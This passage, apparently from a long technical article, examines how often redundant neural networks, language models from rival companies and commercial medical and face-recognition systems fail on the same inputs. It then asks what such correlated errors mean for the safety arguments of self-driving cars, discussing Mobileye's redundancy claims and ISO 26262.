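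He varied the test images by making small changes, such as adding noise or shifting pixels, and measured the share of images that at least one model got right. On digits, the best single classifier was right on 98.91%. At least one version was right on 99.34% with three different algorithms, 99.71% with different network architectures and 99.58% with altered images, so all versions failed together on 0.66%, 0.29% and 0.42% respectively. Altering the input takes little extra work because one trained network can serve as several versions, but those versions all share any gap in its training data, such as a missing type of pedestrian.

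*N-version Machine Learning System*, another page from his group, the Laboratory for System Dependability, also lists different training sets as an option. But its example of varied data is again one network given noisy or rotated images. All the versions failed together on only 1 of 980 handwritten zeros.

In their driving simulator, Nagao and Machida mounted five cameras on the car, 30 cm apart, and ran the same detector on each picture. On average, all five results were wrong on 9.7% of objects. The centre camera alone was wrong on 19.4%, and five different detectors run on the centre picture were all wrong on 4.4%. The cameras record nearly the same scene, and the detector has the same training gaps on every picture. These experiments therefore do not show how to divide training data.

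### A common core with different additions

Developers can avoid the worst failures in the day and night example by giving each network some images from the other's condition. Suppose A trains on all the day images and a tenth of the night images, and B trains on all the night images and a tenth of the day images. The networks then share those two tenths, and the rest of their data differs. The table is based on the assumptions that a network's failure rate in a condition is 1% when it trains on all of that condition's images and rises as a power law with exponent 0.3 as images are removed, and that the two networks fail independently within each condition.

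| Share of the other condition's images | Failure rate in the other condition | Average failure rate | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 25% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.015% |

A small core of shared images removes most of the loss. The estimate in the second row may be too optimistic, because learning curves often don't follow a power law when there are few examples. The networks also share more images in each lower row of the table, which makes their independence harder to believe.

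*BDD100K* indirectly supports the idea of a common core, since the random mix beat the specialist outside daytime. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues come closest to testing it. For one version of CLIP-S, they kept the features (the numbers a network computes from an image before choosing a class) that it had learned from its own collection, and trained only a final layer on ImageNet's labels. This version correctly classified 75.7% of photographs. It therefore shared ImageNet with ResNet-50 and had also learned from a large amount of other material.

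They then combined features from ResNet-50 with features from another model, picked the most varied ones and measured how many they needed for 76% accuracy. The average was 2,304 features when the models differed only in their starting weights, 1,392 when they differed in architecture and 512 when they differed in dataset. The shared labels had not made the two models' features alike. However, these results are for classifying photographs, and CLIP-S also had a different training objective. There seem to be no direct tests for a common core in pairs of driving detectors that count joint misses.

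Unlabelled images, which two networks can share as described earlier, can also supply the core. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) adapts detectors from labelled day images to unlabelled night images. Its labeller, built on the large pretrained model DINO, learns from the day images and then labels the night ones for the detector. With about 19,000 day and 18,000 night training images from the BDD100K collection, the method improved on an earlier method by 9.2% on night images. With such a technique, A could have human labels only for day images and B only for night images, and both networks could still train on day and night images. As with any auto-labelling, the two teams would need different labelling models.

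The choice of what to divide matters as much as the size of the core. If both networks train on day, night, rain and snow, but in different cities and with different cameras, both have training data for night driving. They can still differ on local details, such as a poster that looks like a person or an artefact of one lens. As the American traffic signs show, however, the core has to include anything that every network must recognise in a given country.

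As described earlier, developers can compare a designed split with random halves by training pairs of networks both ways and counting joint failures. They should count separately for each driving condition, because an average over all driving could hide a condition, such as night, in which only one network works.

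## How independent are networks built by separate organisations?

Two rival companies have separate engineers, managers, data collection, labelling and training code, which is almost everything a single developer could separate. If both build a system for the same task, comparing their errors on the same inputs is a natural experiment in how independent this separation makes the systems. Carmakers seldom let outsiders run their networks side by side, so most of the evidence comes from language models. Many companies make them, and researchers can compare their answers to public exam questions one by one.

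Multiple-choice questions also show how often two models give the same wrong answer, a joint failure that comparing their outputs cannot detect.

### The same wrong answer from two companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong option. It covers 71 models answering 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, and 349 models answering 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices.

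Random choice is a weak baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two models can choose the same tempting option without having anything else in common. For a developer who wants a backup, the second model still fails on that question, whatever the reason for the shared error.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models changes its match rate. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, and coming from the same company added only 2 points. The estimate for models from different companies rose to 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company or an architecture mattered more than on HELM (about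 7 and 8 points), and higher accuracy mattered less (5 points).

One unusual pair is Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on the same 22% or so of HELM's questions, roughly 3,100, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of these, all but about four. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models. Two teams working independently could hardly produce this result, so the models probably have a common ancestor.

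In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) use a stricter baseline that allows for tempting wrong options. They had 38 models answer ten sets of exam questions, five times each. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, are both wrong on 12, and give the same wrong answer on 9.

1. At least one model is wrong on 28 questions, so the rate of shared wrong answers is 9/28, or 32%.
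2. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 questions and at least one on 36, a ratio of 11%.
3. Suppose that other models, when they are wrong, choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. The expected rate is then 0.6 × 11%, or about 7%.
4. The score κ is the excess over this expectation divided by the largest possible excess, (0.32 − 0.07)/(1 − 0.07), or about 0.27.

The real pairs had an average κ between 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how different the two models' writing was. Tieman and Markou measured that difference by collecting answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressing two models' answers separately and then together. The more the answers have in common, the smaller the combined file. In the fifth of pairs whose writing differed most, after a correction for how often each character appears, κ was about half as large as in the most similar pairs. Similarity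 of meaning did not predict κ on its own.

A developer could therefore use this test to choose between candidate suppliers, which is better than assuming that different companies' networks make different errors. But the relationship is modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning), and even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than expected.

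Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate agreement, because two models that both pick "B" when unsure will give the same answer. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that a preference for certain answer letters was the largest common pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill. Most of this pattern came from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it is unlikely to explain the overlap between strong models.

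Networks can also be confident in the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a 2026 audit, compared GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 hard science questions and found that they were confident in their shared wrong answers. Only 12 questions had shared wrong answers, and the overlap was not statistically significant. Still, Gottschalk and colleagues saw the same pattern in their small image classifiers, where errors overlapped most when the networks were most confident.

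### Do better models share more errors?

Kim and colleagues' regression suggests that they do, and so does *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), which compared 130 models on two sets of hard questions. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, so that differences in accuracy or a shared developer would not distort the result.

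Their measure, CAPA, starts from the probability that a model gives to each option. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for every option and add up the products, which gives the chance that the two would pick the same one. They average this over all questions to get the observed agreement, and then calculate

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

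where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree with full confidence.

For a yes-or-no task, CAPA equals the error correlation ρ when two networks give definite answers and are each wrong at rate p. Let J be the rate at which both are wrong. As shown earlier, the networks disagree at rate 2(p − J), so they agree at rate 1 − 2(p − J). Independent networks would agree at rate 1 − 2p(1−p). Substituting these two agreement rates into the CAPA formula gives (J − p²)/(p(1−p)), which is ρ.

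CAPA rose with accuracy across the groups. Goel and colleagues checked whether this happened because better models fail only on harder questions, but in their data similarity was only slightly higher on those questions. The trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions. Choosing a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid the trend.

Results differ for programming tasks. Nogueira and colleagues measured how often two generated programs failed the same tests, and scored the overlap by how many standard deviations it lay above chance. Dividing this score by √(T−1), where T is the number of tests, gives ρ. With their ten ordinary tests per problem, the average score of 2.04 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.68. Stronger models tended to have more distinctive failures. The pair of GPT-OSS, the strongest model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80 (ρ ≈ 0.27),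 while a pair of weak models scored 2.40 (ρ = 0.80).

This is weaker evidence against the trend than it looks. GPT-OSS produced far more fully correct programs than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a difference in quality lowers the highest ρ that a pair can reach. Nogueira and colleagues also tested only 12 models. On the other hand, exam questions mostly test knowledge that models learn from similar text, and better models may have absorbed the same misconceptions more thoroughly. It is unknown whether detectors follow the pattern seen with exam questions or with programs.

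Joint failures can become rarer even as the correlation between models' errors (ρ) rises. Suppose two models are each wrong on 40% of questions with ρ = 0.3, and their successors are each wrong on 10% with ρ = 0.6. Joint failures fall from 23% to 6% of questions, so the newer pair is much safer. However, the second model now also fails on 64% of the questions the first gets wrong, up from 58%, so adding it to a single model removes a slightly smaller share of errors.

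Difficult questions also stay difficult across companies and model generations. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) scored the difficulty of questions about the meaning of terms by how strongly Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, favoured the correct answer. The scores predicted other models' errors on terms with their usual meaning. In pairs of one question that GPT-6 Astra got wrong and one it got right, the one it got wrong had the higher difficulty score about 85% of the time. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figure was 92%. GPT-6 Astra made only six errors on these questions, so its figure is rough, but the result is what Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function would predict.

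### What a second company's model adds

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, report ordinary error correlations for seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. On 555 questions, the average ρ between two models was 0.285. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent models:

effective number = N/(1 + (N−1)ρ)

For N = 7, this gives 2.58. Adding more models with the same average correlation would never raise the number above 1/ρ, or about 3.5.

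The average ρ of 0.285 is hard to compare with the values of 0.6 or more for small image classifiers, because the seven models had very different error rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 4.7% of questions and Mistral 7B on 36.8%. Even if Mistral 7B had repeated every one of Gemini's errors, their ρ would have been only about 0.29. The average is therefore a poor measure of how many of the best model's errors the others repeated.

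Voting did not improve accuracy either. The most common answer was right on 88.6% of questions, compared with 95.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same with 15 models, where a majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

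At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but identifying which one requires the answer key. An OR rule would not need to identify it, so the relevant figure for misses would be the 1.6% of questions that every model got wrong.

Models from different companies can fail on the same questions. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of how well models find information on the web, five models using their providers' own search tools all failed on 244 of 423 questions, although two of those results were uncertain. The test is meant to be hard, so this proportion doesn't show how often the models would all fail in everyday use.

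Correlated errors change which models a developer should combine. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if errors were independent, the best group of a given size would contain the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a group with lower average accuracy can do better. In one example, a group from several model families, with an average accuracy of 72%, answered a question correctly, while a group with an average of 81% got it wrong because nearly all its models were GPT models that made the same mistake.

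Kim and colleagues found a case where accuracy mattered more than independence. They simulated a job market in which employers used language models to rank applicants. Employers hired the best people when each used the latest model from a different company, even though these models had more correlated errors than a random selection. Correlated rankings also left more applicants without any interview. If 20 employers each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only 0.3% of people would get no interview anywhere. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not every joint rejection was an error.

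Models from different companies also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of any two models. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecast was too low. But human forecasters face surprises as well, so the models probably also share ways of reasoning about the questions.

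Shared errors also make it less useful to check one company's model with another's. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% right compared with 41%). Every judge scored models higher if their errors resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A judge accepts mistakes that it would make itself, which is also a problem when one network reviews another's labels.

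### Sharing a dataset, a sensor or a base model

Insurers care about correlated errors because they could lead many customers to claim at once. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, researchers at Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler tested three things that separate companies often share. The paper covers images and text as well as the house prices discussed earlier.

To imitate companies that train different models on one public dataset, the researchers trained several kinds of classifier on 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The errors of two small convolutional networks were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of the other kinds of model. The researchers then fine-tuned eight language models from several organisations, including Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft, on the same 900 sentences of financial news. Correlated errors were more widespread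 among these models than among the image classifiers. The researchers attributed this to the models' similar architecture, the transformer, but the shared sentences and overlapping public training text could explain it equally well. They measured the correlations with the coefficient φK, so the values are not comparable with ρ.

A second experiment imitated companies whose data overlap only partly. The researchers trained eight models to predict house prices and left a different input variable out of each. The models' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated. Correlations were strongest among models that lacked a minor variable, such as the number of households, but kept the important ones, such as location and income. By analogy, two driving systems with different secondary sensors may still fail together if both rely mainly on the same kind of camera.

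In the third experiment, the researchers adapted the same set of pretrained models, also called base or foundation models, to several image tasks. A base model that did well on one task tended to do well on others. VGG16 and VGG19, for example, had lower error rates than ResNet50 and ResNet101 on every task. One poor choice of base model could therefore harm many products. But the researchers correlated average error rates across tasks and did not measure how often two channels with the same base model would fail on the same input, for example by missing the same pedestrian.

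### Mammograms and faces

Breast cancer screening resembles pedestrian detection because the targets are rare and a miss is worse than a false alarm. Hospitals can also buy systems from several companies. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) reviews 12 studies covering nine commercial products. It compares screening that includes AI with the usual reading by two radiologists, and this comparison cannot show whether two companies' products miss the same cancers.

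One trial in the review shows how much a very different second reader adds. Two radiologists detected 4.50 cancers per 1,000 women, AI alone detected 4.43, and all three together detected 4.84. The AI therefore added 0.34 per 1,000 to what the radiologists found, and the radiologists added 0.41 to what the AI found. These figures leave out cancers that all three missed, which come to light only if the woman later develops symptoms or has another scan.

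Similar products can also leave out the same cases on purpose. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (2026) compared several algorithms that predict a woman's risk of cancer from her mammograms. None of them could process images of women with implants, or of large breasts that need more than the standard four views, so buying a second one would not help these women. This failure is at least easy to notice, because the system gives no answer.

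High agreement between different companies' algorithms can also be hard to interpret. *Comparison of three algorithms to measure breast density on mammograms* (2026) notes that commercial density algorithms tend to agree with each other more than with radiologists and attributes this to their consistency. Shared errors could also explain it. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a reliable measurement of density to compare the algorithms with.

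*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI models and found that both did better on cases where radiologists agreed more with each other. This suggests that cases hard for people are also hard for both models.

Face recognition offers the best sign that systems built by separate organisations can have different weak spots. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one system and five from East Asian countries into another. At the strict settings that security applications need, the Western system recognised white faces more accurately than East Asian ones, and the East Asian system did the opposite. Averaged over all settings, both systems did better on white faces, which made up most of the database, but the gap was much larger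 for the Western system.

Similarly, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that many algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different Asian people far more often than photographs of two different white people. But some algorithms from Asian companies did not have this gap.

Neither study counted how often two systems failed on the same pair of photographs. But if a gate opens only when both systems report a match, its false match rate cannot exceed the lower of the two systems' rates. For East Asian faces, adding an Asian company's system could therefore remove most of a Western system's excess false matches. The difference may come from the faces in each company's training data, in which case one company could get the same benefit by collecting two datasets.

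### How rival companies end up alike

Separate organisations still draw on common sources, and some of these leave traces in the measurements.

| What companies share | Evidence that it matters | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public text and datasets | Eight base models from several organisations made correlated errors after training on the same sentences | Their architecture was also similar |
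| Pretrained models | The Google and Writer models gave the same answer on 99.87% of shared errors; two related Llama models did so on 97% | Nobody has confirmed a link between Google's and Writer's models |
| Published methods | Models with the same architecture matched on about 8 points more of their shared errors | Models with the same architecture may also share a base model |
| Task definition | No breast cancer risk algorithm in the UK comparison could handle implants | The companies may have had separate technical reasons |

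*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about using AI models to write and test software, lists shared benchmarks as another way that separately built models can come to make similar errors. Companies test their models on the same question sets, so they tend to notice and fix the same weaknesses. The paper also cites a study in which nine models from several companies made broadly the same coding errors. These observations fit the argument but do not show how much the benchmarks contribute.

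Companies may also hire the same labelling supplier, or engineers may move between companies and bring their habits with them. Both are plausible common causes of error, but none of the studies above measures their effect.

### Is it the team or the data?

When two companies' models fail on different inputs, the difference could come from their staff, their data, their computing budgets or all of these. Kim and colleagues could estimate the effect of sharing a company, but not the separate effects of these factors. In the Munich Re experiments, one group of researchers trained or adapted every model, so the results can't show the effect of having separate teams. The studies of generated code have no human teams to compare, because AI models wrote the programs.

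No published experiment seems to isolate what a separate team adds to a pair of neural networks. Knight and Leveson came close for ordinary programs by having students work separately to the same specification, but they did not give the students different training data. Gottschalk and colleagues varied the data and design of their networks, but the same people made all the networks.

An experiment that separates the two effects would need two teams, A and B, and two datasets, 1 and 2. Each team trains two networks on each dataset with different seeds, which makes eight networks, and the researchers test all of them on images from neither dataset. They then compare joint failure rates for four kinds of pair:

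| Pair | Example | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Same team, same data | A1 and A1 with another seed | Only chance in training |
| Different teams, same data | A1 and B1 | The team |
| Same team, different data | A1 and A2 | The data |
| Different teams, different data | A1 and B2 | Both |

If A1 and B1 fail together as often as two training runs of A1 with different seeds, the second team has added no more independence than a new seed would. With only two teams, the result could depend on who was in them, so the experiment would need several teams before anyone could generalise from it. Each team would also have to choose its own design and training method, because prescribing these would remove most of what a separate team can contribute.

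Machine-learning competitions already provide part of what is needed to measure this independence. Dozens of teams train on the same images, and the organisers hold back a test set. If the organisers published each team's errors on each image, researchers could measure the effect of using different teams on shared data with very little extra work. They could not measure the effect of separate labelling guidelines, since every team receives the same labels.

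## How much independence can a safety argument claim?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers of a redundant pair would like to claim in it that the two channels fail independently, because independence would greatly reduce the testing they need.

Suppose a car with two redundant channels may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000,000. Developers who test both channels as one system need about 3 million encounters without a miss, because a system with failure rate p passes 3/p tests in a row only about 5% of the time. If the channels fail independently, each may miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, since both then miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 1,000,000. Developers can show that a channel meets the 1 in 1,000 rate with about 3,700 encounters without a miss, using a slightly stricter confidence level because there are two channels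 to test. With independent failures, developers only have to show that each channel's failure rate is at most the square root of the target rate, or the cube root if there are three channels.

### Trillions of test frames or millions

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much test data independent channels would save for cars on German roads, where people drove at least 250 million kilometres per road death in 2019. In their most favourable case, the car has to be ten times safer than a human driver, perception errors are allowed to cause half of the remaining deaths, and testers need one labelled frame every 10 metres. A direct test then takes 1.5 trillion frames without a fatal error. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's gross domestic product that year. Two independent channels, each with its own test set, would need about 52 million frames in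 total, which a large company could afford to label.

The saving shrinks quickly if the channels' errors correlate. By the formula for joint failures, two channels with error correlation ρ that each fail at a small rate p fail together at a rate of at least about ρp. With ρ = 0.01, each channel may fail at most 100 times as often as the target allows for the pair, compared with about 70,000 times if their errors were independent.

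| Channels' errors | Test frames, two channels | Test frames, three channels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52 million | about 2 million |
| Correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | about 6 billion |

For three channels, the second row also uses an assumed correlation of 0.01 between the third channel's failures and the joint failures of the other two. The three-channel figures differ slightly from the published ones, which apply the correction for several test sets inconsistently. With ρ = 0.58, the value for letters with disjoint training data, testing the two channels separately would take about 2.1 trillion frames, more than testing the pair directly.

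Even under independence, the figure of 52 million depends on an arbitrary choice of how much driving counts as one trial. Gottschalk and colleagues take the square root of the failure rate per kilometre, so a joint failure means that both channels fail somewhere in the same kilometre. If they had used the rate per 10-metre frame, the same argument would have required only about 5 million frames. Any joint failure rate calculated by multiplying two failure rates has this problem, but a rate found by counting joint failures directly does not.

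### What it takes to prove a low correlation

A developer might hope to measure the correlation first and then claim the saving. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate what that would take, using an approximation by the statistician Ronald Fisher. If ρ̂ is the correlation in a sample of N inputs, then ½ ln((1+ρ̂)/(1−ρ̂)) is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√(N−3). For two channels, ρ has to be about as small as the square root of the target rate p_tol. Even if the true correlation is zero and the sample shows exactly zero, confirming this takes about

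N ≈ z²/p_tol

inputs, where z² is 2.7 at 95% confidence. A direct test of the pair takes 3/p_tol, so measuring the correlation saves almost nothing.

Fisher's approximation suits measurements that vary smoothly, but failures are rare yes-or-no events, so it may be inaccurate here. If two independent channels each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the formula requires 2.7 million encounters. Each channel then misses about 2,700 pedestrians, and both miss about three of the same ones. The estimate of ρ depends almost entirely on those three joint misses. If a test finds three, an exact calculation for rare events gives a 95% upper limit of 7.75 on the expected number of joint misses. The developers could then only claim that ρ is below about 0.0019, not the 0.001 they needed. Lowering the limit to 0.001 takes about 6 million encounters, more than twice as many as the formula gives.

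The approximation therefore understates how many encounters are needed, and the conclusion still holds. A developer could manage with 1.5 million encounters if none produced a joint miss, which would happen about 22% of the time with these two channels. But a ρ of 0.001 is too weak a result, because it only limits the joint miss rate to 2 in 1,000,000, twice the target.

Butler and Finelli made the same point earlier about N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They worked at NASA, where some systems were required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per flight. In their example, three program versions vote once a second, and each has a 10⁻⁶ chance of failing per vote. If the versions fail independently, the chance of system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from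 zero to about 10⁻².

The system fails whenever two versions fail together, so each pair's joint failure rate can be no higher than the system's failure rate. Showing that the system fails less than once in a billion hours therefore requires showing that each pair fails together less often than that, and Butler and Finelli saw no way to rewrite the formula without these joint terms.

They also show how a long test can mislead. Suppose one version fails once in 100,000 hours and a second version fails with it in only 1% of those cases, so the two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. They might then assume independence and claim about 3 joint failures in 10 billion hours, which is several hundred times too optimistic.

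Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence for unreliable software but can never confirm it for very reliable software, because joint failures are too rare to observe. The same applies to networks. The correlations described earlier mostly come from classifiers with high error rates, so a developer who applies them to a far better detector is extrapolating.

The result also depends on which quantity the developer extrapolates. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with Knight and Leveson's programs. A pair with one program from each university failed together 30 times more often than independence predicts, but 64 times less often than an average single program. If both development processes improved a hundredfold, holding the first ratio constant would give a joint failure rate of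 about 10⁻⁹, and holding the second constant would give about 10⁻⁷. Popov and colleagues say that no theory justifies choosing either. The second is the cautious choice for a safety argument. It also agrees better with the results for the image classifiers described earlier, whose error correlation hardly fell as their error rates fell.

Popov and colleagues also doubt that a safety argument should claim an average rate of joint failure. Suppose half of all projects produce a pair that never fails together, and the other half produce a pair that fails together twice in a million demands. A developer has one pair and does not know which kind it is. The average rate is 1 in a million, and about 57% of these pairs would get through a million demands without a joint failure. If every pair failed at the average rate, only 37% would.

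### Mobileye's two subsystems

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has applied the multiplication argument to real cars. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Each builds its own model of the surroundings. The company ran a separate fleet of development cars for each, and compared the result to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. It expected the design to reduce the data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

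Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, set out the arithmetic for Intel, which owned Mobileye.

1. A human driver causes an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours. A million self-driving cars that were 20 times better would still have one accident every hour, so Weast aims for 10 million hours between failures.
2. Each subsystem needs to reach only 10,000 hours between failures that could cause a crash. He estimates that 100 cars could demonstrate this in a few months.
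3. If the subsystems fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, ten times better than the goal.

Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, although his figures give 2,000. The third step depends entirely on the subsystems failing independently. The table keeps his 10,000 hours for each subsystem and varies the share of one subsystem's failures that the other repeats.

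| Share of failures repeated | Hours between joint failures | Compared with Weast's human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 100 million | 2,000 times better |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 200 times better |
| 1% | 1 million | 20 times better |
| 10% | 100,000 | 2 times better |
| 24% | about 42,000 | slightly worse |
| 58% | about 17,000 | 3 times worse |

The 24% corresponds to the average error correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues measured when networks saw the same digit from different angles, and the 58% corresponds to their result for letters with disjoint training data. Neither was measured on a camera and a lidar. The table shows how much depends on the share of one subsystem's failures that the other repeats, which Weast assumes. To meet his goal, that share can be at most one in a thousand. Showing this would take about 3,000 camera failures with no simultaneous failure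 of the radar and lidar. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, that is 30 million hours of driving, the same as testing the complete car against the 10-million-hour goal.

The objection comes from the general literature on redundancy, and Mobileye's published work partly answers it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which presents the company's model of safe driving, uses a weaker condition than full independence. The joint failure rate can be up to c times the product of the two separate rates, and the paper describes this condition as likely to hold. With Weast's numbers, c can be at most 10. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average pair of programs failed together 36 times as often as the product of their rates. The condition also gets harder to meet as the subsystems improve. If the second subsystem always repeats 1% of the first one's failures,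 c is 10 when each fails once in 1,000 hours and 100 when each fails once in 10,000.

The physical argument for different sensors is strong. Weast's examples are mud on a camera lens, which doesn't affect radar, and large metal plates on the road, which can confuse radar but not a camera. Some causes affect both subsystems, though, such as a parked van that hides a child from cameras and lidar alike. Both subsystems also come from one company, so a mistake in its definition of a relevant object could affect both.

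Despite these doubts, Mobileye claims on its website that multiplying the two subsystems' miss rates gives the rate at which the whole car overlooks an important object. A Mobileye press release more cautiously describes the design as "believed to deliver" a longer time between failures. None of these documents reports how often the two subsystems failed on the same object. Mobileye also expects to validate software updates on the smaller amount of data. But retraining can create new joint failures, as described earlier, and testing the camera subsystem alone would not reveal them.

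Even a count of joint failures would be weak evidence about the effect of separate data or separate teams. Mobileye's subsystems use different sensors, different training recordings and different algorithms, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each difference contributes. A developer who runs two networks on the same camera therefore cannot apply Mobileye's result to that system.

Mobileye has since changed the design. Its account of its 2024 event on driving and artificial intelligence describes a "Primary, Guardian, Fallback" system. For a yes-or-no decision such as braking, the car follows the camera if the radar agrees with it, and otherwise follows the lidar. When the camera and radar disagree, the lidar must match one of them, so this is a majority vote among three sensors. The same scheme also applies to decisions with many possible answers, such as the shape of the lane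 ahead, where all three systems could disagree and leave no majority.

The majority vote reduces false braking, but it fails when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If each sensor fails once in 10,000 hours and each pair shares 1% of those failures, the vote fails between 1 and 3 times in a million hours, depending on how often all three fail at once.

Mobileye also no longer rests its whole safety argument on time between failures. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls a long time between failures "critical" but "not sufficient", and adds a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risks. Shashua, the chief executive, explained in a 2025 talk, reported by Driving Vision News in *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, that the company uses the methods of ISO 21448 against unreasonable risks, such as failing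 to react to a baby lying on the road. It uses redundancy against rare errors that nobody can easily predict or reproduce. This division makes sense given the evidence on shared errors. Redundancy works best against scattered errors. Repeatable errors may well affect several channels, but engineers can find and fix them on a test track.

### What guidance and standards accept

Published guidance is more cautious than the multiplication argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov drew on the TIGARS project to write *Mitigating potential deviations*, practical advice for the University of York on machine learning in vehicles. They recommend diversity as a sound principle, but tell developers not to assume independent failures and to estimate any correlation from experimental data where possible. Their suggested ways to introduce diversity include different training sets, network designs and development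 tools. They also recommend a test team independent of the developers.

They also suggest dividing the driving task between networks, and tried this on a small radio-controlled car. One network decided whether the car was on a straight or in a corner, then passed the image to a network trained for that case. This did considerably better than a single network in early offline tests. However, the first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist, so it became a single point of failure for both specialist networks.

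The project's larger vehicle, a converted golf cart, shows a practical limit of having two channels. It measured distance with a stereo camera and a lidar, and when they disagreed, the computer had no majority to follow. The engineers decided to trust the lidar more and use the camera as a check. Bloomfield and colleagues note that this works as long as the camera is never right when the lidar is wrong, so the value of this arrangement depends on which failures the two sensors share.

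The automotive standard ISO 26262 lets designers spread a requirement over redundant elements if they are sufficiently independent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* interprets clause 5.4.4 of part 9 in the 2018 edition as also requiring each channel to satisfy the original safety requirement by itself before developers may build it to a lower integrity level. Otherwise, the channels must keep the original level.

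This condition matters for voting systems. If the car brakes whenever one channel reports a pedestrian, each channel can in principle meet the braking requirement alone. In a two-out-of-three vote, no single channel can make the car brake, so on this reading the vote would not seem to qualify for a reduction. The framework discusses an architecture of this kind and compares it with BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more safety limits, each from a different sensor channel.

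Standards can also recommend diversity without quantifying its benefit. Popov and colleagues report that ISO 26262, as of 2014, listed diverse design as "highly recommended" for detecting software errors at its most demanding safety level. They separate two decisions that such a recommendation can lead people to confuse. At the start of a project, a developer asks whether diversity is likely to be worth its cost, and a rough answer is enough. At the end, an assessor asks how safe this particular product is, and knowing that the developer used a recommended method isn't enough to answer that.

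Popov and colleagues compare only keeping the developments separate with also requiring different designs or methods for each version. Their mathematical result favours the second approach, which holds up well in the worst case, even when nobody knows in advance which method will produce the more reliable version.

### Counting joint errors

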